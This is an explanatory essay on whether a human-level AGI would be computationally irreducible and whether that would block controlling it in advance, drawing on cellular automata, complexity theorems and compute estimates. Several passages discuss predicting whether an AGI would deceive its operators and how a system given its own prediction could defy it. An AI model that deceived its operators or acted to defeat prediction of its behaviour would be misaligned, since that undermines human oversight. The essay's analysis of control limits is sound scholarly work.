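# Would a human-level AGI be computationally irreducible, and does it matter for controlling it?

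## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less computation than the process itself performs. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed the idea in the early 1980s while studying very simple computer programs. Several writers on AI safety have since applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that people handle. They argue that such a system would do a great deal of computing and that predicting what it will do would take about as much, so nobody could understand or control it beforehand.

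### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. *The cost premise.* A human-level AGI needs a very large computation even for simple questions.
2. *The no-shortcut premise.* Nobody can find the AGI's output with substantially less computation than the AGI uses.
3. *The step to safety.* The facts that matter for safety, such as whether the AGI would ever deceive its operators, are also out of reach of any cheap method.
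4. *The conclusion.* So nobody can control the AGI in advance, that is, limit or shape its behaviour by means of what they know about it before they put it to use.

Each step in the argument can be true while the next is false. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from one to a trillion, one at a time, performs about a trillion additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total in three operations. A computation can be large only because its method is wasteful, so its size doesn't show that it has no shortcut.

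Suppose a program has no shortcut and ends by lighting either a green lamp or a red one. Predicting the colour takes about as much computation as running the program. But anyone who reads the last line of the code can see that the program will never send an email, so if the worry is about emails, the safety-relevant fact is easy to establish without running it.

Step 3 can hold without step 4 because developers can still find out what a system does, even when that takes a lot of computation. Before release, they can run the finished system in full on a large number of test cases and change it according to what they see, which counts as control in advance. Whether the test cases resemble the situations the system will encounter after release is a hard question, but it is separate from how much computation each run takes.

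The no-shortcut premise matters for control only if the other premise, that running the AGI takes a lot of resources, is also true. If an AGI were irreducible but took few resources to run, a safety team could run an isolated copy and observe what it does, so irreducibility would hardly hinder them.

Wolfram himself has linked irreducibility to AI safety. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, listed irreducibility among the known limits on predicting programs, and Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, used it to argue against the hope that researchers could predict an AGI from its internal workings. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discussed the connection in 2023. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, claim to prove that nobody can fully align an AGI with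 human values. Not all of these writers go as far as step 4. Park thinks simple limits on what an AGI can do have a realistic chance of working.

### A rule with a shortcut and a rule without a known one

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram uses the formula for a single idealised planet orbiting a star as his model of a shortcut. The formula gives the planet's position on any date without anyone having to trace the motion in between. He uses cellular automata as examples of processes with and without such shortcuts. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black or white cells with a rule that sets each cell's colour in the next row from the current colours of that cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, which Wolfram numbers from 0 to 255.

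Under Rule 90, a cell is black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black on the previous step. The online encyclopedia MathWorld lists the first rows that grow from a single black cell, with 1 for black: 1, 101, 10001, 1010101. The pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers coloured black and the even numbers left white. After t steps, the cell x places to the right of the starting cell (negative x means left) is white if t + x is odd. If t + x is even, the formula Wolfram gives makes the cell black exactly when the binomial coefficient C(t, (t + x)/2) is odd.

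At t = 1,000,000 that coefficient can have about 300,000 decimal digits, but we can tell whether it is odd without computing it. By a criterion that goes back to the mathematician Édouard Lucas, C(t, k) is odd exactly when k, written in binary, never has a 1 in a place where t has a 0. In the third row of the list, for example, t = 2, which is 10 in binary, and k is 00, 01 or 10. Only 01 has a 1 where t has a 0, so the middle cell is white and the outer two are black, as listed.

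For t = 1,000,000, the binary form is 11110100001001000000, which has 20 digits. For the cell 48,576 places to the right of the start, k, which is half of t + x, is 524,288, or a 1 followed by nineteen zeros in binary. Its single 1 falls where t also has a 1, so the cell is black. Two places further right, k is 524,289, whose last digit is a 1 where t has a 0, so the cell is white. A direct run would have updated roughly a trillion cells to reach the same answers. The number of black cells in the whole row is 2 raised to the number of 1s in t. Since t has seven 1s, there are 128 black cells in a row more than two million cells wide.

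Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. If p, q and r are the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the new cell is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, which makes a regular nested pattern and has a complete algebraic theory. In Rule 30, the "centre column", which runs straight down from the starting cell, begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and continues with no known pattern.

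Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes effort that grows at least in proportion to n. The direct method takes effort that grows as n². Wolfram strongly suspects that the answer to the third question is yes and that Rule 30 is irreducible, but he has no proof. Mathematicians rarely prove that a particular computation has no faster method, and almost all the lower bounds they have are weak.

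A yes would also leave room for a large shortcut. Finding the millionth cell directly takes on the order of a trillion updates. A method whose effort grew in proportion to n might need only a few million operations, reducing the work by a factor of several hundred thousand, and the answer to the prize question would still be yes. Wolfram calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and he does not doubt that some method beats n². So even for the standard example of an irreducible process, he conjectures only that the shortcut has a limit, which is a weaker claim than that predicting the process must take as much computation as running it.

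*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (September 2026) contains a partial result that bears on the contrast with Rule 90, though it leaves all three prize questions unanswered. A tiny machine can carry out the digit test for Rule 90, because it only has to read the digits of t and k in pairs and remember whether a forbidden pair has come up. The paper shows that a machine with a fixed number of internal states needs at least 8,191 states to compute the nth cell of Rule 30's centre column by reading the binary digits of n from last to first. This rules out the simplest digit tricks but no other kind of method. A full answer could come soon, since AI systems have helped to solve hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (November 2026).

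Wolfram argues from cellular automata to AGI using his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which says roughly that almost every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple is as sophisticated a computation as any other. He infers that repetitive and nested behaviour is always reducible and that practically everything else is irreducible. An AGI's behaviour would be neither repetitive nor nested, so on this view it would almost certainly be irreducible. But the principle is a conjecture, and Wolfram grants that some aspect of it could turn out to be invalid. Nobody has proved irreducibility even for Rule 30, a cellular automaton whose rule fits on one line, so a confident claim about an AGI that nobody has specified has to rest on the principle or on analogy.

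### Random, chaotic, undecidable, opaque

Irreducibility is easy to confuse with several neighbouring ideas, and the confusion matters because each of them would call for a different remedy.

Rule 30 involves no chance, so everyone who runs it from the same start gets the same column. People call the column random because statistical tests fail to find a pattern in it, but a sequence can pass such tests and still be easy to predict. For example, the digits of Champernowne's number come from writing 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on in a row. Every block of digits appears in it as often as any other block of the same length, yet we can find its trillionth digit with a little arithmetic.

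A chaotic process magnifies small errors in the starting conditions, so forecasts based on imperfect measurements soon go wrong. An irreducible process can't be predicted with less computation than it takes to run, even when the starting conditions are known perfectly. Rule 90 is chaotic in this sense but not irreducible. Flipping one cell in its starting row causes a disturbance that spreads one cell further in both directions at every step, yet the digit test, applied once for each black cell in the starting row, still gives the exact colour of any later cell.

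A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable when no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program. The usual example is whether a program will ever halt. The colour of the trillionth cell in Rule 30's centre column is a different sort of question, because running the rule is guaranteed to finish and give the answer, and only the amount of computation needed is uncertain. Proofs of undecidability typically concern behaviour over unlimited time, and Wolfram points out that they don't establish how long any particular result takes to compute.

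Opacity is an observer's lack of understanding of a system. Large neural networks are opaque, and interpretability research tries to make them less so by studying their internal workings to explain or predict their behaviour. Rule 30 is completely transparent, but nobody can predict its centre column with little computation. Wolfram points out that even with a complete model of a thing, its consequences may be irreducibly hard to work out. So interpretability research could fully explain how a network works, and predicting the network's exact output could still take a lot of computation. Conversely, a program that computes Rule 90 from scrambled, unreadable code is opaque, but a person who knows what it computes can predict its output with pencil and paper.

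### What a prediction of a human-level AGI would have to say

People often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms. Yampolskiy, in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, objects that humans are not general intelligences, so a truly general system would not be a human-level one. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues define AGI as a system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, and that definition suits the argument here. A human-level AGI is then a system that performs these tasks about as well as a capable person, and it need not be better than people at any of them. The difference from superintelligence matters because some of the best-known arguments about unpredictability concern superintelligence. Yampolskiy's 2019 proof, for instance, assumes a system smarter than any person, so it does not apply unchanged to a human-level AGI.

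A fine-grained prediction specifies exactly what a system will output or do at each step, while a coarse-grained prediction specifies only the broad class of output or behaviour. Yampolskiy gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself board games. Their developers did not know which move each program would make at each turn, but they knew it would try to win, and both programs won.

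The no-shortcut premise concerns a system's fine details, and step 3 extends it to large-scale behaviour. Rule 30 is a reason not to make that extension automatically, because much about it can be computed quickly even though its centre column seemingly cannot. Near the right-hand edge, the pattern is regular enough that *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* follows the outermost 121 diagonals down to row 2^40, about the trillionth, where a full run would take roughly 10^24 updates. There are also exact facts about the rule's behaviour over all possible starting rows. Wolfram notes that if a fair coin toss sets the colour of each starting cell, every block of colours of a given length is equally likely to appear in any column. The proof works because the left neighbour acts as a fresh coin toss, so the new cell is equally likely to be black or white whatever the other two cells are. The proof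 does not help with the centre column that grows from a single black cell.

A single deterministic rule can therefore have outputs that nobody knows how to predict with little computation, a region where prediction is easy, and averages that are easy to prove. Whether checking "this AGI will never deceive its operators" is more like predicting a cell in the centre column or one near the edge depends on how the AGI works and how broad the class of behaviour is. The definition of irreducibility does not settle this, so step 3 needs a separate argument.

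## How much computation a simple question takes

Of the four steps, the premise about how much computation is needed is the easiest to check against numbers. Human brains and large language models both answer simple questions, and there are estimates of how much computation each uses. The test case here is "What is 2 plus 3?", which a person can answer within two seconds.

### Two seconds of a human brain

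The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts.

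Carlsmith's main method counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another, and an average synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second. So 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

He compared this with other methods. One scales up from artificial networks that imitate the retina or part of the visual cortex. Another uses the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, to calculate an upper limit on the brain's computation. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warns that these are rough estimates and that neuroscientists have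 no consensus on them.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, reworked the calculation and got a lower estimate. He thinks 10^14 is a much better guess than 10^15 for the number of synapses, and that 1 FLOP per signal is enough. He also thinks programmers who understood the brain's learning methods could implement them directly, with perhaps a hundredth of the computation needed to simulate nerve cells. He calls 10^14 FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound for running an AGI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. A high-end gaming graphics card from early 2023 runs at about that speed. In June 2024 Byrnes raised his estimate of the memory such a system needs by a factor of ten, but he still concluded that one gaming PC would probably be enough.

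When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second for a human-parity AGI, measured five years after its first demonstration. That is 3,000 times his upper bound, so none of these figures is reliable on its own.

At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain, two seconds of thought take 2 × 10^15 FLOP. That total covers everything the brain does in those two seconds, including processing smells, so the arithmetic must take less.

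### The same question put to a language model

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs its network once for each token. Each of the network's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, so a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. For these models, only the parameters active on that token add to the FLOP count, according to *Inference economics of language models* (2025).

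The French company Mistral reports that its model Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active (Mistral, 2026). When the preview came out in October, Gerke's *Large 4* gave about 49 billion active parameters, which would lower the results by 6%. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, each token takes about 1.04 × 10^11 FLOP. The totals below are calculated from the published figures, not measured.

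| Computation | Working | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, two seconds, low estimate | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Brain, two seconds, central estimate | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Brain, two seconds, high estimate | 2 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^17 |
| Mistral Large 4, 20-token answer | 20 × 1.04 × 10^11 | 2.1 × 10^12 |
| Mistral Large 4, 10,000 tokens of reasoning | 10,000 × 1.04 × 10^11 | 1.04 × 10^15 |

The short answer takes about a thousandth of the central brain estimate and a tenth of the low one. The long reasoning trace takes about half the central estimate. Reading the question adds a little, since the model has to process those tokens too. The rule also leaves out some of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this computation grows with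 the square of the text's length. This omission hardly matters for 20 tokens, but it makes the figure for 10,000 somewhat too low.

Whether 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP is "very large" depends on whether a person or a computer does the arithmetic. A person doing one operation per second would need about 66,000 years. The gaming card in Byrnes's estimate could do that much arithmetic in about a fortieth of a second, though the model would not fit in its memory. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that all the examples on the model card run on eight graphics processors. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens, the 20-token answer costs about four thousandths of a cent and the 10,000-token trace about two cents. The computer is the fairer comparison, because people who want to predict an AI system have computers too.

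A system can have a wide range of abilities without using all of its parameters every time. Mistral Large 4 has a mixture-of-experts design, which leaves about 95% of its parameters idle on any given token. Although the model falls short of a human-level AGI, its design counts against the argument that generality itself requires a lot of computation, because a system able to do anything a person can might have to use all of its machinery even to add 2 and 3.

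The premise is more plausible for questions that are short but hard. "Does this proof contain a mistake?" is only six words long, but answering it may take a lot of computation. That computation comes from the difficulty of the problem, though, so a person or a special-purpose program might need a lot of it too.

### Nine hundred tokens on 2 plus 3

There is evidence that some AI systems use a lot of computation on trivial questions. Reasoning models, which OpenAI's o1 made prominent in 2024, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models for the sum 2+3. The reasoning models gave the same answer as conventional ones but used 1,953% more tokens on average, or about 20 times as many.

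One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote 901 tokens. It reached the right answer after 39 tokens, then reached it twelve more times with methods that included counting objects, subtracting as a check, and converting the numbers into binary and Roman numerals. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the whole response from this 32-billion-parameter model works out to about 5.8 × 10^13 FLOP, more than 95% of it used after the first correct answer.

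Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on standard sets of math problems. When the reasoning models got a problem right, their first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time. On MATH500, a set of competition questions, QwQ produced an average of 3.7 solutions per problem at the two lowest difficulty levels and 3.0 at the two highest. It still used more tokens on the harder problems, because each solution was longer.

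Some of the extra tokens are useful, as a comparison with a conventional model shows. On primary-school problems, QwQ averaged 742 tokens and scored 96.9%, while Llama-3.3-70B averaged 166 and scored 95.6%. On MATH500, QwQ averaged 2,408 tokens and scored 93.0%, while Llama averaged 553 and scored 75.4%. The comparison is rough because the models differ in more than the length of their reasoning, but long reasoning seems to improve accuracy a lot on hard problems and very little on easy ones.

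Much of the excess could also be removed. The researchers had QwQ write ten responses to each training problem and discarded those with wrong answers. They then cut the redundant solutions from the remaining responses and trained the model to prefer these shortened versions to its longest responses. The trained model used 48.6% fewer tokens on MATH500 and was as accurate as before. If the questions had required the long traces, this training would have lowered accuracy.

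Later work covers more than mathematics. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) tests for overlong reasoning on simple queries across many domains and difficulty levels. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) pairs simple questions with harder reasoning tasks. Models that answered without separate reasoning scored between 80.7% and 97.4% on the simple questions, and between 3.5% and 32.1% on the hard ones. Even Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, got 89.0% of the simple questions right. By the 2-FLOP rule, a 20-token answer from this model takes about 7 × 10^10 FLOP, a thirtieth of the figure for Mistral Large 4.

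A language model also typically uses the same amount of computation for every token, however easy the token is to produce. Du, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Token Cost?*, found that when a model with 0.5 billion parameters is given the correct text so far, it picks the same next token as a 72-billion-parameter model 92–95% of the time, but it loses 54 percentage points of accuracy when it has to answer alone. So the amount of computation a model uses is a poor guide to how much a given question needs.

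### Running a system and finding it

The premise about how much computation an AGI needs applies to running it. Finding one through training can take enormously more. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Developers do this training once, however many times the model is used.

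Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, describes an extreme case of this gap in *Computation complexity of AGI design*. Kosoy argues that designing an AGI from scratch may be computationally intractable even though the finished system would run efficiently. Kosoy scores programs by their intelligence, so designing an AGI means searching for a program with a high score. Kosoy conjectures that the work of this search grows exponentially with the program's length, so that each added bit multiplies the work by some constant factor.

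The support for the conjecture is mostly analogy. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, tries every possible program as an explanation of the data, which makes it uncomputable. Limiting each program to T steps makes it computable, but the total number of steps then grows roughly as T × 2^T. Even for T = 100, that is about 10^32 steps. Kosoy also compares AGI to NP-complete problems. A fast general method for solving any one of these would also solve a vast range of other problems. An AGI would be a similar "magic wand", since people could give it any problem, and tools this powerful often seem to be mathematically impossible.

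One objection is that evolution also had limited computing resources, yet it produced human intelligence. Kosoy answers that evolution may have been absurdly lucky. In an infinite universe, even a very unlikely event happens somewhere, and observers exist only in the places where this one did. This answer defends the conjecture, but it also means that the one known success is hardly evidence against it. Kosoy later added a note calling the post's treatment of this point badly oversimplified.

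A more serious weakness came up in the discussion under the post. Exponential growth describes what happens as programs get longer, but it doesn't determine how hard it is to reach a fixed level of ability. Kosoy agreed that human-level AGI might still be feasible with the resources people have. Another commenter objected that complexity theory is a bad analogy for reaching a fixed level of intelligence. Later developments also weigh against the conjecture near the human level. Kosoy saw the human ability to find patterns as close to Solomonoff induction, and ordinary training has since produced systems that find patterns well enough to help solve long-standing mathematical problems.

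Even if Kosoy is right, it doesn't follow that an AGI would take a lot of computation to run. It follows only that people can't find an AGI by searching for one and would have to copy the design of the brain instead. Kosoy's score takes a program's running time into account, so a program whose start-up computations took extremely long would score poorly and would not count as an AGI. The difficulty of building an AGI is therefore not evidence that questioning it would take a lot of computation.

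### Why a large bill does not rule out a cheaper route

None of the figures above can establish the premise that an AGI *needs* a very large computation. If a brain answers a question with at most 2 × 10^15 FLOP, then that much is enough, but some other method might use far less. Carlsmith says of his own estimates that showing an amount is enough is generally easier than showing it is required, and that the most efficient way of doing a task need not resemble the brain's.

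In December 2025 Byrnes added an illustration from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly on a PC struggled to reach full speed even at 3 gigahertz, roughly a thousand times faster than the console. In the 1990s, less exact imitations had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs. They sometimes got pixels wrong and needed patches for particular games, but a player would have recognised the game at once. Anyone who knew only the perfect imitation would have overestimated the computing power needed to play the game by a factor of more than a hundred. The less exact imitations worked because they gave up exactness in details that players didn't care about, and a coarse-grained prediction does the same.

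Chess shows the same gap between the computation a brain uses and the amount a task needs. People once thought chess drew on the whole of human intelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play it far better than any person. Byrnes checked this roughly and found it plausible, because superhuman chess takes a network of perhaps 50 million parameters or fewer, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Better methods also reduce the computation needed. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, the researcher Richard Ngo cites an OpenAI estimate that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold over seven years.

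A shortcut may not always exist, because some tasks require a minimum amount of computation. Byrnes mentions an argument for one such minimum. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligence could probably get human-level intelligence to run on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. A critic replied that a system that sees in real time has to do at least a few operations on every pixel of every video frame, which is already more than a 286 can manage. The argument works because it applies to any program that has to look at all of its input. For a typed question, the same reasoning only shows that a program must do enough computation to read a few words. Showing that an AGI needs vastly more than that would require a proof about every program that could do the job, which measurements of existing brains and models can't provide.

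## Theorems about computational shortcuts

Mathematicians can prove that some computations have no large shortcut. Such a proof applies to every program that could do the computation, including programs nobody has written. But these computations are either ones that mathematicians built for the purpose or the hardest cases of a general problem, so applying the results to an AGI requires a further argument.

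### A definition that allows proofs

Wolfram informally described a process as irreducible if the only way to reach its nth state is to go through all the earlier ones. Taken literally, this is too strict. A program could compute every row of a cellular automaton with black and white swapped, and swap them back only in the last row. It would never pass through the automaton's own rows, yet nobody would call it a shortcut. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) proposed a definition that handles such cases.

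They measure computation in steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol per step. The number of steps depends on the number of tapes, which they show with the task of checking whether a word is a palindrome. A machine with one tape has to carry each letter from one end of the word to the other, so for 1,000 letters its head makes about 500,000 moves. A machine with two tapes can copy the word, then read one copy forwards and the other backwards, in about 3,000 moves. In general, a word of n letters takes on the order of n² steps on one tape and n on two. Whether a faster method exists therefore depends on which machines are allowed, so a definition of irreducibility has to specify them. A one-tape machine can do the work of a machine with any number of tapes in roughly the square of the time, which limits the difference.

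A constant-factor speedup doesn't make a process reducible. For any machine that takes T(n) steps and any ε > 0, another machine does the same computation in εT(n) + n steps. So an irreducible process can still have a predictor that needs a thousand times fewer steps.

Let f(n) be the nth state of the process, coded as a number. An enumerating machine computes f(n) by writing out f(1), f(2), …, f(n) in order. Let T(n) be the time the fastest enumerating machine takes to do this. Another machine *approximates* the fastest enumerating machine if it writes intermediate results r(1), r(2), …, r(n−1) on the way to its answer, and one fixed program P can turn each r(i) into f(i) in F(i) steps. F(n) must become negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time per state, as n grows (F(n) = o(T(n)/n)). The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes it approximates the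 fastest enumerating machine.

It follows that no machine can compute an irreducible f faster than the fastest enumerating machine, except by a constant factor. Any machine that computes f becomes an enumerating machine if we pause it at each r(i) and run P to write down f(i). The pauses add negligible time to the total, and by assumption the new machine can't be faster than the fastest enumerating machine, so the original can't be either.

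The limit on F turned out to be too tight, because the nth row of an automaton can be 2n + 1 cells wide. P then needs about 2n steps to write the row, while T(n)/n is only about n. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) loosened the limit to allow a constant multiple of the average. He also separated "strongly" irreducible functions, which have no shortcut for any n, from irreducible ones, which lack one for infinitely many n. An irreducible process can therefore be trivial to predict half the time. For example, a function that equals 1 at every even n and is hard to compute at every odd n is irreducible but not strongly so.

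Nobody has proved that any explicit example meets the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye listed candidates, including Rule 30, Rule 110, the nth prime number and 2ⁿ written in decimal. The last shows that first impressions can be unreliable, because repeated squaring and doubling reaches 2¹⁰⁰ by computing only nine of the first hundred powers of 2. For large n, this method with fast multiplication is far quicker than doubling n times. Zwirn noted in 2013 that a machine computing 3ⁿ can skip intermediate values.

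The definition also applies only to infinite series of questions. For a single question with a known answer, the fastest program is one that prints the answer. A network with a maximum input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so a table could in principle hold all its answers, though it would be impractically large. To call such a network irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense, one would first have to describe an infinite family of larger networks or longer tasks that includes it.

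### Programs that defy their predictor

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, does give examples of computations without a large shortcut. By this theorem, a computer with enough extra time can solve problems that no program solves in the original time. For instance, there are yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in about n² log² n steps and no program can solve in n². The proof builds a program that contradicts its own predictor:

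1. Suppose a predictor takes the code of any program, together with an input, and always returns the answer that the program gives within a time limit T. Suppose also that the predictor itself finishes comfortably within T.
2. Write a program D that takes a piece of code k. D uses the predictor to find out what k answers when its input is its own code, and then gives the opposite answer.
3. Since the predictor is fast, D also finishes within T, so the predictor ought to work on D.
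4. Now run D on its own code. If the predictor returns "yes" for this case, D answers "no", and if the predictor returns "no", D answers "yes". The predictor is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) applied this reasoning to people, animals and machines that make decisions. He writes f(d, k) for decision-maker d's answer to question k within a time limit T, counting silence as "no", and defines g(k) = NOT f(k, k). If some program could compute f in time T, then g would be one of the decision-makers, and g(g) would have to equal both f(g, g) and its opposite. A slower program can compute g in time proportional to at most T², so the computation always finishes, but no program can complete it within T.

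Zwirn and Delahaye also conclude that no universal machine (one that can run any program given its code) can be sped up by more than a factor of about log² n. An all-purpose predictor can therefore be only slightly faster than an all-purpose simulator.

Lloyd concludes that any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decision-maker does. He thinks this explains why people feel free even if physics determines what they do. His proof doesn't support his stronger claim that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the person deciding. The proof covers only general methods, and it shows only that they are sometimes slower. Lloyd's appendix contains a counterexample. For years he studied the menu of a Santa Fe restaurant at length, felt that anything was possible, and then ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife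 had known all along he would.

Besides a predictor, the construction requires that D have access to the prediction in time to use it and be disposed to do the opposite. There is no contradiction if the forecaster hides the prediction from D, or if the predictor uses so much more computation than D has that D can't finish running it. If D follows the prediction instead of doing the opposite, every prediction about D comes true.

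The time hierarchy theorem also doesn't establish whether a given program has a shortcut. The program that adds the numbers from one to a trillion has one, but the theorem can't be used to distinguish it from a program that has none. A defender of the no-shortcut premise could reply that a general system can take on any task, so someone could give an AGI the code of D and ask it to work out the answer. That answer might well be as hard to predict as the theorem implies. But this is a worst-case result, and it doesn't make the AGI's answer to a question like "What is 2 plus 3?" any harder to predict.

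### Rule 110 and parallel computers

A predictor could also save time by using many processors at once. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of that length. Sorting a list and multiplying matrices are in NC. Most researchers believe that some problems in P are outside NC because each step depends on the result of the one before, but nobody has proved this.

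If any problems are inherently serial in this way, the P-complete problems are among them. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it with very little computation. So a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P.

Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. Under this rule, a cell turns white if it and both neighbours have the same colour, or if only its left neighbour is black. Otherwise it turns black. Matthew Cook had already proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. But in the translation known at the time, the number of steps grew exponentially. A Turing machine that ran for 100 steps might have needed something like 2¹⁰⁰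 steps of Rule 110, so a quick way to predict the automaton would not have helped predict the machine. Neary and Woods showed that Rule 110 can simulate Turing machines with only polynomial growth in the number of steps. Anyone can therefore get the result of a polynomial-time computation by encoding the computation in a starting row, predicting the automaton, and reading off the answer.

If P and NC differ, no parallel computer of reasonable size can reduce t steps of Rule 110 to a number of rounds that grows like a power of log t. For a million steps, log₂ t is about 20, so a method that took (log₂ t)² rounds would need only about 400. A parallel computer with one processor per cell can compute each row in one round, so it needs t rounds, while a single processor needs about t² updates. The theorem doesn't exclude smaller savings, such as a parallel method that needs √t rounds or a serial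 method that beats t².

Like the time hierarchy theorem, this is a worst-case result. It concerns all possible starting rows, including elaborate ones that encode a computer program, so it leaves open how hard it is to predict the pattern that grows from a single black cell.

### One pass and ten thousand passes

The difference between serial and parallel work matters for language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers whose internal numbers have a precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. They proved that circuits of a fixed depth can reproduce a single pass through any such transformer. Each gate in these circuits only checks whether enough of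 its inputs are on, and the number of gates grows polynomially with the input's length.

Such circuits can compute only what is in NC. So if P and NC differ, no transformer of this kind can solve a P-complete problem, such as predicting Rule 110, in one pass for inputs of every length. Making the network wider or training it for longer would not help.

Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can store intermediate results in the text and build on them. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a logarithmic number of intermediate tokens adds only a little power. With a polynomial number, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, under a mild change to the standard design. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial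 Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues obtained similar results for networks with fixed precision. They also trained small transformers on serial tasks, such as composing a long sequence of permutations, and found that networks with few layers did far better when they could write out the steps.

A network with 100 layers runs those layers in sequence to produce one token. To write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it runs a million layers in sequence, because it can't start on a token before it has chosen the previous one. If a language model's behaviour is irreducible in the sense that parallel computers can't speed it up much, the main reason would be this long chain rather than the 100 layers behind each token. An AGI that answered simple questions in a few tokens would have a much shorter chain, and so little scope for this kind of irreducibility.

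A fixed depth limits how long the computation has to take, but not how much arithmetic it involves. These theorems don't establish whether the computation in a single pass has an equivalent that takes less arithmetic. They also describe what transformers can do with suitable parameters, whereas a trained network may use its serial steps for very little, as QwQ-32B-Preview did when it kept reworking 2+3.

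A finished text is also much quicker to check than to write. A single pass of the network over all 10,000 tokens shows whether each one is the token it would have generated. So someone who could guess the text with little computation could confirm a correct guess without generating the tokens one at a time.

### Predictors that contain a copy

The results so far all concern time. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, argue that time is the wrong thing to measure if the question is whether an agent is the source of its own decisions. They point out that Wolfram gave no exact definition of irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye gave one, but they had to make many detailed choices, and it is unclear how many functions satisfy their definition.

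Krumm and Müller imagine a cook called John, who chooses his breakfast each morning from thousands of dishes. Some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan him and his apartment perfectly and lock a computer simulating them in a safe. The computer may work out his choice before breakfast or long after it. Krumm and Müller think the timing makes no difference to whether John chose freely. They think it matters whether the computer could have worked out his choice without containing some counterpart of his thoughts about his wife.

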